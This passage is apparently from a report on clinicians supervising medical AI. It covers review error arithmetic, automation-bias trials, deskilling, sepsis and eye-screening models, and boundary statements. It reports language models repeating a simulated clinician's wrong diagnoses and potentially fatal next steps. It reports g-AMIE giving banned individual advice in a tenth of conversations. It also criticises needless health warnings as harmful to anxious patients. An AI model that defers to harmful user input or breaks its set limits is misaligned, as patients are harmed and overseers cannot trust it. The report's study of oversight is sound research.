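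Needless warnings also harm people directly. *Position* (2025), a paper on over-cautious health advice from language models, cites research suggesting that 30% to 50% of people who look up health questions online already have health anxiety. Advising them to see a doctor just in case may worsen the anxiety that made them search. The paper accepts such caution as a temporary measure while models are unreliable, but not as a permanent standard.

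Needless deferrals also take up clinicians' time, and a deferral helps only if the clinician finds the information the system lacked. If a clinician reviewed all 1,000 patients with sore calves, about one in 50 would have a clot, and the clinician could easily miss it without asking about operations.

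## Whether clinicians catch the errors of the AI systems they supervise

A hospital can have a clinician review every answer an AI system gives, rather than rely on the system to hand over its difficult cases. The *JAMA* essay predicts that this will worsen results once the system is more accurate than the clinician.

### The arithmetic of review

Suppose an AI system is wrong in 100 of 10,000 cases. A clinician reviews every case, corrects 60 of the 100 errors and wrongly overturns 198 (2%) of the 9,900 correct answers. The review leaves 40 of the original errors and adds 198 new ones, so the total rises from 100 to 238.

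In general, let *e* be the share of answers that the AI system gets wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and *w* the share of correct answers that the reviewer wrongly overturns. Review reduces the number of errors when

*c* × *e* > *w* × (1 − *e*)

or, after rearranging,

*c* / *w* > (1 − *e*) / *e*

In the example the left side is 30 and the right side is 99. To break even, the clinician could overturn no more than 60 of the correct answers, or about 0.6%. The same clinician would be a great help to a less accurate system:

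| AI errors in 10,000 cases | Errors corrected (60%) | Correct answers spoiled (2%) | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 600 | 180 | 580 |
| 500 | 300 | 190 | 390 |
| 100 | 60 | 198 | 238 |
| 10 | 6 | 200 | 204 |

This clinician reduces errors only if the system is wrong in more than about 3.2% of cases. A hospital that measured the benefit of review with an older system therefore can't assume that review will still reduce errors after an upgrade.

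The calculation treats all errors as equally bad. If the AI system's 100 errors were all missed diagnoses and the clinician's 198 were all false alarms, the review would prevent 60 misses but add 198 false alarms. It would be worthwhile to anyone who considers a miss more than 3.3 times as bad as a false alarm. If the clinician instead dismissed correct warnings, the review would do even more harm than a simple count of errors shows.

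Automation bias lowers *c*, because clinicians who trust a system too much don't correct its errors. Automation neglect raises *w*. Telling clinicians to be more sceptical will probably raise both *c* and *w*, and telling them to trust the system will probably lower both. A clinician who approves everything has a *c* and a *w* of zero, so the review neither corrects errors nor adds any. To improve on an accurate system, clinicians have to get better at telling its wrong answers from its right ones.

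### What the pooled experiments found

The essay relies mainly on a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* The meta-analysis pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment tested people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. The experiments measured performance in different ways, so the researchers expressed every difference in standard deviations (Hedges' *g*). By convention, a difference of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

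| Comparison | Hedges' *g* (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) |
| The same, where people were better than AI | +0.46 (0.28 to 0.66) |
| The same, where AI was better than people | −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37) |

AI advice usually helped people, but where the AI system was more accurate than they were, they would have done better still by accepting all its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one study, in which the AI system was 73% accurate at both. People detected fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI system's help, which was still less accurate than the AI system alone. They identified birds in photographs with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI system's help. The researchers suggest that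 people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI system.

The results support the essay on tasks in which AI is more accurate, at least as people and AI usually work together, but they are weaker evidence about medical supervision. Medical Economics reports that at least 20 of the 106 experiments were in medicine, so up to 86 were not. In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI output, which resembles a clinician's review. But a reviewer has many errors to find when an AI system is wrong about a quarter of the time. A clinician supervising a system with a 1% error rate would have to find one wrong answer among 99 right ones, and might stop looking carefully.

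People judging a hotel review or a photograph of a bird also see only what the AI system sees. A clinician who has met the patient may know some of the missing context (U), which could raise *c* without raising *w*. The meta-analysis can't show how often this happens.

Vaccaro and colleagues think that where rare errors are extremely harmful, as in radiology, it may still be worth including people who can prevent some of them, even if AI is more accurate on average. They also suggest giving AI only the parts of a task that it does better. Just three of the experiments had divided a task this way in advance, and their average gain was too uncertain to show whether this helps (*g* = 0.22, confidence interval −0.42 to 0.87).

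In October 2026 the same team repeated the analysis for generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*), pooling 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two, people or AI, did better alone (*g* = −0.35, confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). The second figure rests on only 171 results, because most experiments never tested the AI system alone. Better models had therefore not removed the problem. Experiments that divided the work between people and AI had better results, which fits the case for role separation, but they may also have differed in other ways.

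AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers for this update. The researchers themselves checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check. The results closely match those from 2024, which people compiled by hand, so a large error in the overall pattern is less likely.

Reviews limited to medicine seem more favourable. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, which covers 140 studies published between January 2015 and October 2025, found that most of them reported benefits for clinicians working with AI. This need not contradict the meta-analyses, because a clinician can improve with AI advice and still do worse than the AI system alone. The studies usually measured short-term task performance and seldom measured patient outcomes, so the evidence doesn't establish that oversight worsens care. It does show that a hospital shouldn't assume a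 clinician's review will improve on an AI system that outperforms its clinicians.

### Following wrong advice

Experiments on automation bias give clinicians advice that the researchers know to be wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for cancer, with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating for about 80% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and for only 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better when the suggestion was wrong, but they still rated only 46% of those mammograms correctly, compared with 82% when it was right.

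The errors in that experiment were more common than a hospital would tolerate, and the suggestions were ratings with no reasoning to examine. A language model explains its answer, which gives a physician more to check but may also make a mistake more persuasive. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of language-model advice in Pakistan between June and August 2025. The physicians had first taken a 20-hour course on AI. According to the trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, the course included strategies for evaluating a language model's output.

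*When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial, reports that 44 of these physicians worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT if they wished. One group received correct suggestions, while researchers inserted clinically significant errors into some of the other group's suggestions. About 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT. Those who received flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, so the course and the freedom to ignore ChatGPT did not fully protect them.

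Both groups in the trial had access to AI, so part of the gap may come from the good advice the second group didn't get, as well as from the bad advice that misled it. A third group without AI would have shown whether the flawed advice made physicians perform worse than they would have on their own.

Clinicians also ignore good advice, as the clinical officers in the Kenyan trial often did. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), a trial with 72 physicians, calls the goal "trust calibration", meaning that physicians should examine advice more closely when it is less accurate. A nudge that made physicians doubt all advice equally would not achieve this, because they would reject more of the good advice along with the bad.

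### Who should give an opinion first

One proposed remedy is to have clinicians make their own diagnosis before they see the AI system's, so that its answer can't influence their first judgement. An earlier trial let physicians question GPT-4 as they liked. The model alone reached a median diagnostic reasoning score of 92%, while physicians using it reached 76%, according to epocrates. Physicians without the model scored 74%, so access to it made almost no difference.

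In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) suspected that the way physicians used the model was partly to blame. They wrote instructions that made GPT-4 analyse each case separately from the clinician, compare the two sets of diagnoses and comment on the disagreements. They randomly assigned sessions of American physicians to see the AI analysis either before or after giving their own answers. Seventy physicians completed 254 cases in total, all drawn from the six written cases used in the earlier trial.

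| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| Physicians first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then physicians | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Both orders helped. The overall difference between them was three points, which could easily be due to chance, since the trial was designed to detect a difference of ten. On the final diagnosis and the next steps, which matter most for the patient, physicians who saw the AI analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). One would expect the opposite if protecting the first judgement were the main concern. However, the AI system was usually right in this trial, so being influenced by it usually helped.

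When physicians answered first and then saw the AI analysis, their scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%. Almost all the drops were of one point out of four. The benefits clearly outweighed the harm, but these scores measure how well AI corrects physicians. The trial does not show how many of the AI system's errors the physicians corrected.

Everett and colleagues plausibly attribute the improvement over the earlier trial to the new design, but their physicians also had more experience with generative AI. Only 8% had never used it, compared with 32% in the earlier trial. The score for AI alone came from just 30 responses, too few to show whether the physicians did as well as the AI system. The cases also supplied the history, examination and test results in writing. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) notes more generally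 that such studies isolate complex reasoning and leave out much of clinical practice.

*Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) compared clinicians with PULSE, an AI system that searches the medical literature and proposes diagnoses, on 82 difficult hormonal and metabolic cases. PULSE's first choice was correct in 57.3% of cases. One senior specialist working alone reached 65.9%, while junior specialists averaged 34.6% and residents 23.4%.

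Five junior specialists diagnosed every case alone, then saw PULSE's answers and could change their own. They corrected between 35% and 47% of their initial errors and finished with 47.6% to 56.1% of cases right. All five improved but still did worse than PULSE. Three other junior specialists and three residents saw PULSE's answers from the start. Their accuracy ranged from 45.1% to 62.2%, and the highest scorer, a resident, did better than PULSE alone.

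The physicians who began on their own usually ended up agreeing with PULSE, while those who saw its answers from the start disagreed with it more often. This is surprising, because early advice is supposed to make people less independent. Some physicians in the second group were right where PULSE was wrong in up to 17% of cases, and some were wrong where it was right in up to 24%. However, the groups were small and consisted of different people, so individual habits could explain much of the difference.

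PULSE's errors had a pattern that an expert could learn to look for. The system tended to choose rare or elaborate explanations without enough evidence, and to suggest cancer too readily. For example, it could attribute a patient's high calcium level to a tumour when the cause was long immobility. A reviewer who knows this can check such answers more carefully and leave the others alone, which should raise *c* without raising *w* much.

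### Clinicians who mislead the AI system

A clinician's opinion can also influence the AI system's. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the physicians who answered first pasted their diagnoses into the chat along with the case. The model had instructions to make its own analysis regardless. The researchers later compared 29 cases from each group. The model's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of the cases where it had received them, and in 3% of the cases where it had not.

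*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The study used 21 versions of eight language models, which differed partly in how much reasoning they did before answering. Each model first diagnosed each case alone. It then received the case again with a simulated clinician's diagnoses and proposed next steps, and instructions to do its own analysis.

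When the clinician's list contained the correct diagnosis, the model's list was 20.4 percentage points more likely to contain it too. Some of this gain must be copying. When the clinician's list left out the correct diagnosis, the model's accuracy fell by 5.4 points on average. GPT-4o, the oldest of the well-known models tested, lost 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro was hardly affected. More reasoning made GPT-5 harder to mislead but made no consistent difference to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

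The misleading clinician also proposed next steps that someone without the right diagnosis might choose. Independent clinicians had rated how much harm each step could do. On average, the models repeated 32% of the steps that could lead to death. GPT-4o repeated 78% of them, and Gemini 3 Pro at its highest reasoning setting repeated 11%.

Running the same model 20 times and keeping only the recommendations that appeared in more than half of the runs reduced the average for potentially fatal steps from 32% to 5%. This takes 20 times as much computing and could discard a good suggestion that the model makes only occasionally. In three newer models, telling the model that the clinician was unsure also recovered accuracy without losing the benefit of good advice.

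The clinicians in this experiment were simulated, and a real one might notice their own bad suggestion when the model repeated it. But the experiment reveals a weakness in using AI as a second opinion. A physician who wrongly suspects pneumonia, tells the model so and then sees pneumonia on its list may feel more certain, although the model has only repeated the physician's idea. This adds to the difficulty radiologists have had in combining an AI prediction with an opinion based on the same evidence. A hospital can avoid the problem by having the software and the clinician each record a diagnosis before receiving the other's. The clinician can then compare two diagnoses that did not influence each other.

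### Experience and time

Less experienced clinicians have more to gain from AI but less of the knowledge needed to detect its mistakes. Residents who saw PULSE's answers from the start were more than twice as accurate as residents without it. They could have achieved this by accepting most of its answers, so their accuracy is a poor measure of how well they catch its errors.

Experts more often have the opposite problem. The *JAMA* essay cites research, summarised by epocrates, in which people undervalued advice from algorithms in 75% of studies, most strongly when they had a lot of expertise. Experts may therefore catch more AI errors but also overturn more correct answers. In Everett and colleagues' trial, years of experience made no significant difference, but nearly all the physicians were internists or internal medicine residents, and they saw mostly good advice. The mammography experiment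 supports choosing a senior clinician as supervisor when an undetected error would be dangerous, but no single result shows that a senior clinician is always the better choice.

There is less direct evidence on time pressure. HIFA's *The Lancet* (2026) quotes a viewpoint by Abulibdeh and colleagues, who argue that busy clinicians often review AI output only superficially, making oversight "symbolic rather than substantive". They blame time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints. This is an argument rather than a measurement, but some clinicians in the AMIE study had no chance to read the AI conversation before seeing the patient.

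The trials gave clinicians much more time than large-scale supervision would. The physicians in Everett and colleagues' trial spent about 11 minutes on each case and were told to put quality before quantity. At that rate, reviewing 10,000 answers would take about 1,800 hours, roughly a year's work for one doctor. At one minute each, it would take 167 hours. A hospital that relies on the shorter review can't assume its clinicians will catch as many errors as physicians did in a trial. It could save time by reviewing only the doubtful answers, but it would then depend on the AI system to identify them.

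### Whether clinicians lose the skill to supervise

A clinician who relies on AI may become worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can highlight possible growths on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced such software. They looked only at examinations performed without the software, in the three months before and after its introduction.

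In colonoscopies performed without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterward. The doctors were experienced, so the fall can't be explained by trainees who had never learned to work alone. If it reflects a real loss of skill, the loss was remarkably fast.

The study was observational, however, so something else may have changed between the two periods. The centres performed many more colonoscopies after the software arrived (1,382, including those with AI), so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. The patients may also have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. Detection with AI in the later period was 25.3%, also lower than the earlier rate without it. Loss of skill could explain part of that fall too, but a change in patients or workload would explain both falls more simply. A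 stronger study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without the software, then test both groups without AI.

The study's task, finding adenomas without help, also differs from supervision. A doctor could get worse at it and still judge well whether a highlighted spot is an adenoma. But a supervisor also has to notice adenomas the software failed to highlight, which takes much the same skill as finding them without help.

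Even a modest loss of skill could cancel the benefit of review. In the earlier table, reviewing a system with 500 errors removed a net 110. If *c* fell from 60% to 38% and *w* stayed the same, that gain would disappear. Emanuel and his co-authors treat this risk as a reason to expect physicians to fall further behind AI. A hospital that wants to keep human supervisors could instead have them diagnose some cases without AI, which would keep them in practice and reveal any decline in their skill.

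### The dispute over the clinician in the loop

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, *BMJ*, May 2026) argues that having clinicians review AI output shifts responsibility for the safety of AI from developers to doctors without reliably protecting patients. The Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend such review. According to the paper, this assumes that clinicians who are already short of time can care for patients and also catch errors in complex software whose workings they can't see.

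In one example, an endocrinologist examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and judges a lump to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the warning could lead to an unnecessary biopsy. Overriding it means documenting the reasons and reassuring the patient, and if the tool is right, the delay harms the patient and the doctor may be liable. The doctor therefore has reasons to accept the warning that are unrelated to its accuracy. Under such pressure, a clinician could recognise an AI error and still fail to correct it.

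Clinicians' ability to catch errors matters most where nobody else has checked the software. Toro-Tobon and colleagues point out that regulators oversee diagnostic AI in radiology as a medical device, while general-purpose language models and hospitals' own risk scores often escape regulation. In the United States, clinicians may have to do more of the checking, because the FDA relaxed its requirements for decision-support software in January 2026. In *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, Goodman and Morgan (2026) expect many tools that suggest diagnoses to reach clinics without the agency's review.

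The best reply is that review need not be an empty formality, even though a clinician's presence doesn't guarantee safety. A commentary by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen, summarised in Duke Health's *Comment*, lists four conditions for effective oversight. Clinicians need to know the system, have time to assess its output, have the authority to challenge it and be able to intervene in practice. Much of the evidence of failure comes from settings that lack at least one of these. The clinicians who never read AMIE's conversations had no time to do so, and the endocrinologist has formal authority but may face consequences for using it.

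The main alternative to checking every answer is to rely on the AI system to call a clinician when a case goes beyond its limits, and defenders of review can point out that AI systems do this badly. Goodman and Morgan compare a supervisor who waits for such calls to a school principal who learns of a problem only when a student turns up at the office. Language models often fail to notice that a decisive fact is missing, and no system can distinguish between patients whose inputs are identical. A clinician who has spoken to the patient, though an imperfect reviewer, may catch an error that the system would never have reported.

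This reply is persuasive when the clinician sees the patient and the diagnosis depends on facts outside the record. It is much weaker when the clinician receives the same image or text as a more accurate system and has a minute to approve its answer. The four conditions would take a lot of resources to meet in that setting, and meeting them might still not give the clinician any information that the system lacks.

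A hospital could find out which situation it is in by measuring *c*, the share of AI errors that reviewers catch, and *w*, the share of correct answers that they overturn. To estimate *c*, it could mix 100 deliberate AI errors into the reviewers' ordinary work and intercept them before they affected a patient. If reviewers caught 60, the true rate would probably lie between 50% and 70%. Measuring *w* is harder, because with an accurate system the difference between help and harm can be small. In the opening example, review breaks even if reviewers overturn 0.6% of correct answers and more than doubles the errors if they overturn 2%, a difference between 6 and 20 in every 1,000 correct answers. Planted errors may also be easier to catch than real ones, especially if the real ones come from a fact missing from the record.

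## Stating a system's limits before and during use

Reviewers can concentrate on an AI system's weak points only if they know what they are. American hospitals had relied on one widely used warning system for about three years before outside researchers described its main limit.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs and can kill. Doctors find it hard to recognise early, and *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that each hour's delay in treatment is associated with a 4% rise in mortality. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies software to more than half of American hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it.

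*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%. About one in eight of the stays with alerts involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63, where chance would give 0.5. The model identified 183 patients with sepsis whom clinicians had not treated in time, the group for whom an alert might have made a difference.

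Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained why Epic's model fell short in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had defined sepsis by hospital billing and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to identify patients whose sepsis clinicians had already recognised. When the Michigan team removed scores from after a clinician had intervened, much of the accuracy disappeared.

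Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Singh himself said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides defined sepsis and its onset differently. But hospitals wanted to find patients whose sepsis nobody had noticed, and the model had learned to do an easier task. AUCs at other hospitals ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

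Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses a clinical definition of sepsis, and each hospital can tune it on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92. The second version did better than the first in all four systems, but the right cut-off still depended on the hospital. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed a cut-off of 14, while Emory, in Atlanta, needed 37.

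Epic states that the new version's scores from a patient's first hour are unreliable until blood count results arrive, and it advises leaving those scores out. The researchers therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis within that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 9.8% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30.1% at Michigan. If they count as missed, the share of Michigan's sepsis cases that the model catches falls from 60% to about 42% (0.60 × 0.699). A hospital that knows this can speed up its blood counts or have nurses check new arrivals for sepsis.

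### What a boundary statement contains

A boundary statement specifies what a system was validated for, what it cannot detect, and who takes over outside those limits. It should begin with exactly what the system predicts or detects, including what its developers counted as a correct answer. For example, "predicts sepsis" was too vague to help a hospital. Most buyers would have hesitated if the description had been "predicts, at about the time a clinician starts treatment, which patients the hospital will bill for sepsis."

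The statement then gives the range of patients, inputs and machines for which the system has been validated, along with its measured accuracy in that range. Listing what has been tested is safer than listing known failures, because anything missing from the list then counts as untested.

A statement of a system's limits should name the findings the system does not look for. A patient who hears "no pneumonia" may think nothing is wrong with their lungs.

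The list of missing facts that would change a system's answer is the hardest part of a statement of limits to write, and general warnings leave it out. Software cannot distinguish between patients whose inputs are identical, so the statement has to include the questions a person should ask. Almost any fact about a patient might matter, so the list should include only those that would change the diagnosis or the next step and that somebody in the room can find out.

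Finally, the statement specifies who takes over, how soon, and what information they need. An instruction such as "refer if in doubt" leaves these details to be settled while the patient waits.

### An example for the chest X-ray

The statement below and its figures are invented. The statement is for software like the classifier that received identical X-rays of two 60-year-old men, one with a history suggesting pneumonia and the other lung cancer.

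> This software estimates the probability that a shadow on an adult's chest X-ray is pneumonia. The maker tested version 3 on 6,000 front-view X-rays of adults who came to three emergency departments with a cough or fever, and compared the results with the diagnosis two doctors agreed on after six weeks of follow-up. The software detected 91% of pneumonias and correctly ruled out pneumonia in 84% of patients without it. Nobody has tested it on children, on X-rays taken in bed, or on patients who have had lung surgery, so it should not be used for them. It does not detect lung cancer, tuberculosis, a collapsed lung or a blood clot, and its score is no guide to any of these. The software receives only the image, so before acting on the score, the clinician should ask whether the patient has coughed up blood, has lost weight without trying, or has smoked for many years and has no fever now.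 If any answer is yes, or if nobody can answer, the clinician should set the score aside, and the duty chest physician takes over the diagnosis the same day. The chest physician should receive the X-ray, any earlier ones, the answers, and a list of the questions nobody could answer. The doctor who ordered the X-ray stays responsible until the chest physician confirms taking over. If the patient is breathless at rest, confused, or coughing up more than streaks of blood, the clinician should call the emergency team without waiting for a score.

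Many products instead carry a sentence such as "This result is not a diagnosis. Please consult a doctor." The earlier example with 300 patients shows the difference. If the hospital treats all of them for pneumonia, it is wrong about 90, of whom 80 have a history like the second man's. If staff ask the questions in the statement and patients answer correctly, the hospital sends 100 patients to the chest physician, including those 80. Ten wrong diagnoses remain among the patients with typical symptoms.

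The general advice applies equally to all 300. If half of them follow it, regardless of their history, 150 see a doctor and about 45 of the 90 wrong diagnoses get a second look. The doctor also doesn't know why the software's answer might be wrong. The advice may protect the maker in a dispute, but it gives the patient and the doctor nothing to act on.

### An autonomous test for diabetic eye disease

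The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised its first autonomous diagnostic AI in April 2018. The system, IDx-DR, checks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Staff at a family doctor's practice photograph both eyes, and the software returns a result that no clinician has to interpret.

The FDA's summary of its decision limits IDx-DR to detecting "more than mild" retinopathy in adults with diabetes who have not already been diagnosed with retinopathy, using one camera model, the Topcon NW400. I.M. Matters' *First AI device approved to detect diabetic retinopathy* (2018) lists the patients who should not have the test, including people with lasting vision loss, blurred vision or floaters, people who have had laser treatment, surgery or injections in the eye, and pregnant women. Pregnant women are excluded because retinopathy can worsen very fast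 in pregnancy, according to the FDA announcement reproduced by Drug Discovery and Development.

Patients who test negative are told to "rescreen in 12 months", according to Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy*. The disease usually progresses slowly, so yearly screening gives the test a second chance to detect it. But a pregnant woman might lose sight before the next screening.

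Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested IDx-DR on patients from ten primary care sites. The maker's own staff took part in the research, but an independent reading centre graded the reference images, which specialist photographers had taken with better equipment. The 852 patients with a usable reference grading had these results:

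| IDx-DR result | More than mild retinopathy | Mild or none |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 173 | 65 |
| Negative | 25 | 556 |
| Insufficient image quality | 10 | 23 |

Among patients who got a result, IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 87.4% and a specificity of 89.5%. It flagged all 16 patients with the most advanced form of the disease. Another 40 patients had no usable reference grading, and if IDx-DR had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%.

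The bottom row, which counts patients without a result, matters for stating the system's limits. Ten of these 33 patients had the disease, so a clinic that recorded them all as "nothing found" would detect 173 of 208 cases (83%). If it referred them all, it would detect 183 (88%). According to Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, a page that reproduces the FDA summary, the clinic must immediately retest such a patient or refer them to an eye specialist. Failure to get a result even after drops have widened the pupils can itself be a sign of sight-threatening retinopathy or a cataract.

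The summary also states that IDx-DR does not screen for glaucoma, another common cause of blindness. In the trial, 11 patients had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the test flagged only 5 of them. Some of the other six may have had glaucoma but gone home reassured by a negative result for diabetic retinopathy. Later products have a similar scope. In *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026) tested their product, AEYE-DS, on people with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy.

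### Software that reports only normal X-rays

ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, writes the final report on a chest X-ray without a radiologist, but only when it classifies the image as normal with high confidence. It passes everything else to a radiologist. In 2022 it received the European CE mark, which allows a company to sell a device across the EU.

Oxipit's *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?* explains the restriction. Radiologists often disagree about subtle findings, and they know the patient's history, whereas the software has only the image. Oxipit recommends that hospitals introduce ChestLink in three stages. The software first runs on the hospital's old X-rays, then drafts reports that staff monitor, and finally reports alone. The first stage measures how much of the work the software can take over at that hospital, which can't be known from a label.

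*Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2023) tested software that AuntMinnie's *AI autonomous reporting could improve workflows* identifies as ChestLink, using old X-rays of 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. ChestLink withheld a normal report for 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays (99.1%) and for all but one of the 617 critical ones. The hospitals' original reports had identified 72.3% of the abnormal X-rays. ChestLink issued normal reports for only 120 of the 429 normal X-rays, or 7.8% of all the X-rays in the study.

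The software had a sensitivity of 99.1%, but 10 of its 130 normal reports, or one in 13, were for X-rays with some abnormality. The share was this high because abnormal X-rays were very common in these hospitals. Oxipit says that up to 80% of X-rays in primary care may be normal. At that proportion and with the same error rates, 1,000 patients would yield about 224 correct normal reports and two wrong ones, so fewer than one in 100 normal reports would be wrong. The statements for a hospital and a family practice should therefore give different figures, although the software is the same.

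Oxipit is less careful in describing what its ChestLink software determines. Its page says that the software must be sure "that the patient is healthy without any doubt", which no image can establish. In *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) point out that a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is normal. They add that "normal" has no standard meaning, since some researchers count old scars and minor variations as normal and others do not. They want manufacturers to disclose their definition.

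### A system that takes the history and leaves advice to a physician

ChestLink finishes some cases and does nothing on the rest, while Google's guardrailed AMIE (g-AMIE) does only part of the work on every case. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes how g-AMIE questions a patient by text, works out a diagnosis and a plan, and sends both to a physician rather than to the patient.

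The system must not give individual medical advice, which the researchers define as a diagnosis tailored to the patient or a tailored recommendation, such as a drug, a test or a referral. Worried patients will ask for both, and a language model trained to be helpful may provide them. A second program therefore checks every message before the patient sees it and can rewrite it up to three times.

When the conversation ends, g-AMIE writes a note in the standard medical SOAP format, which covers the patient's account, measurements and examination findings, the assessment, and the plan. It also drafts a message to the patient. The physician sees the note beside the full transcript, makes any necessary edits, and either approves the message or arranges to speak to the patient.

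In each of 60 scenarios, an actor playing a patient talked to g-AMIE, to a primary care physician, and to a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, all under the same ban on individual advice. Independent physicians judged that g-AMIE gave no such advice in 90.0% of its conversations, so in the other tenth some advice got past the second program. g-AMIE asked about 64.2% of the warning signs that examiners considered important, compared with 40.0% for the primary care physicians and 51.7% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. It took a better history than the clinicians did, but still left the supervising physician without information on more than a third of the warning signs.

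Supervision took physicians about 40% less time than a full text consultation had in an earlier study. But independent physicians approved of the supervisor's decision in only half of g-AMIE's cases, and the supervisors' edits made the diagnosis worse in 21.7%. Vedadi and colleagues caution that none of these clinicians normally work this way, so the study probably underestimates them. Even so, dividing the work clearly did not guarantee that the supervisors' final review went well.

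### Limits in the label and limits checked for each patient

A system's label can fully specify some limits before use, but others depend on the patient, and for those the label can only require that someone or something check each case.

| Who can check the limit | When | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital | Once, before installation | The eye test needs a Topcon NW400 camera |
| The software | For every patient | The retinal photographs are sharp enough |
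| Staff | For every patient | The patient is not pregnant and has no floaters |
| Nobody | Only later, through follow-up or an audit | A tumour is not visible on the X-ray |

Limits are most dependable when the software checks them, because it can withhold the answer. IDx-DR gives no disease result for a blurred photograph, so nobody can act on a result from an unusable image. Software could also enforce Epic's first-hour limit, since the patient's record shows whether a blood count is available.

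When staff have to check a system's limits, the check works only if they ask the patient. In a hypothetical example, 50 of 1,000 patients who come for the eye test have blurred vision or another reason not to take it. If staff ask four out of five patients, about ten of the 50 take the test anyway, and any of them with a negative result may wait a year to see a specialist. The software could require an answer to each question before it starts, which would move these facts from the missing context (U) into the recorded inputs (X). A busy assistant may still tick "no" eight times in a row without asking, so the hospital would have to compare some of the answers with what patients later tell the eye specialist.

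The situation in the bottom row is the reason for repeat screening and follow-up appointments. A boundary statement can include when the patient should return and which symptoms warrant an earlier visit.

### Handing over when time is short

A SOAP note starts with the patient's account and ends with the plan. That order suits a physician who has ten minutes and wants to form an independent opinion, but in an emergency the reader needs the plan first. Vedadi and colleagues show a real g-AMIE note that did not mention that the patient might need hospital care. Supervising physicians often had to add this kind of warning to notes by both g-AMIE and the clinicians.

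An urgent handover should open with what has to happen and by when. It then needs the facts that make the case urgent, the reason the system's answer does not apply, the important facts that nobody knows, and where the patient is. The following message is constructed for a patient like the second man with the shadow on his lung:

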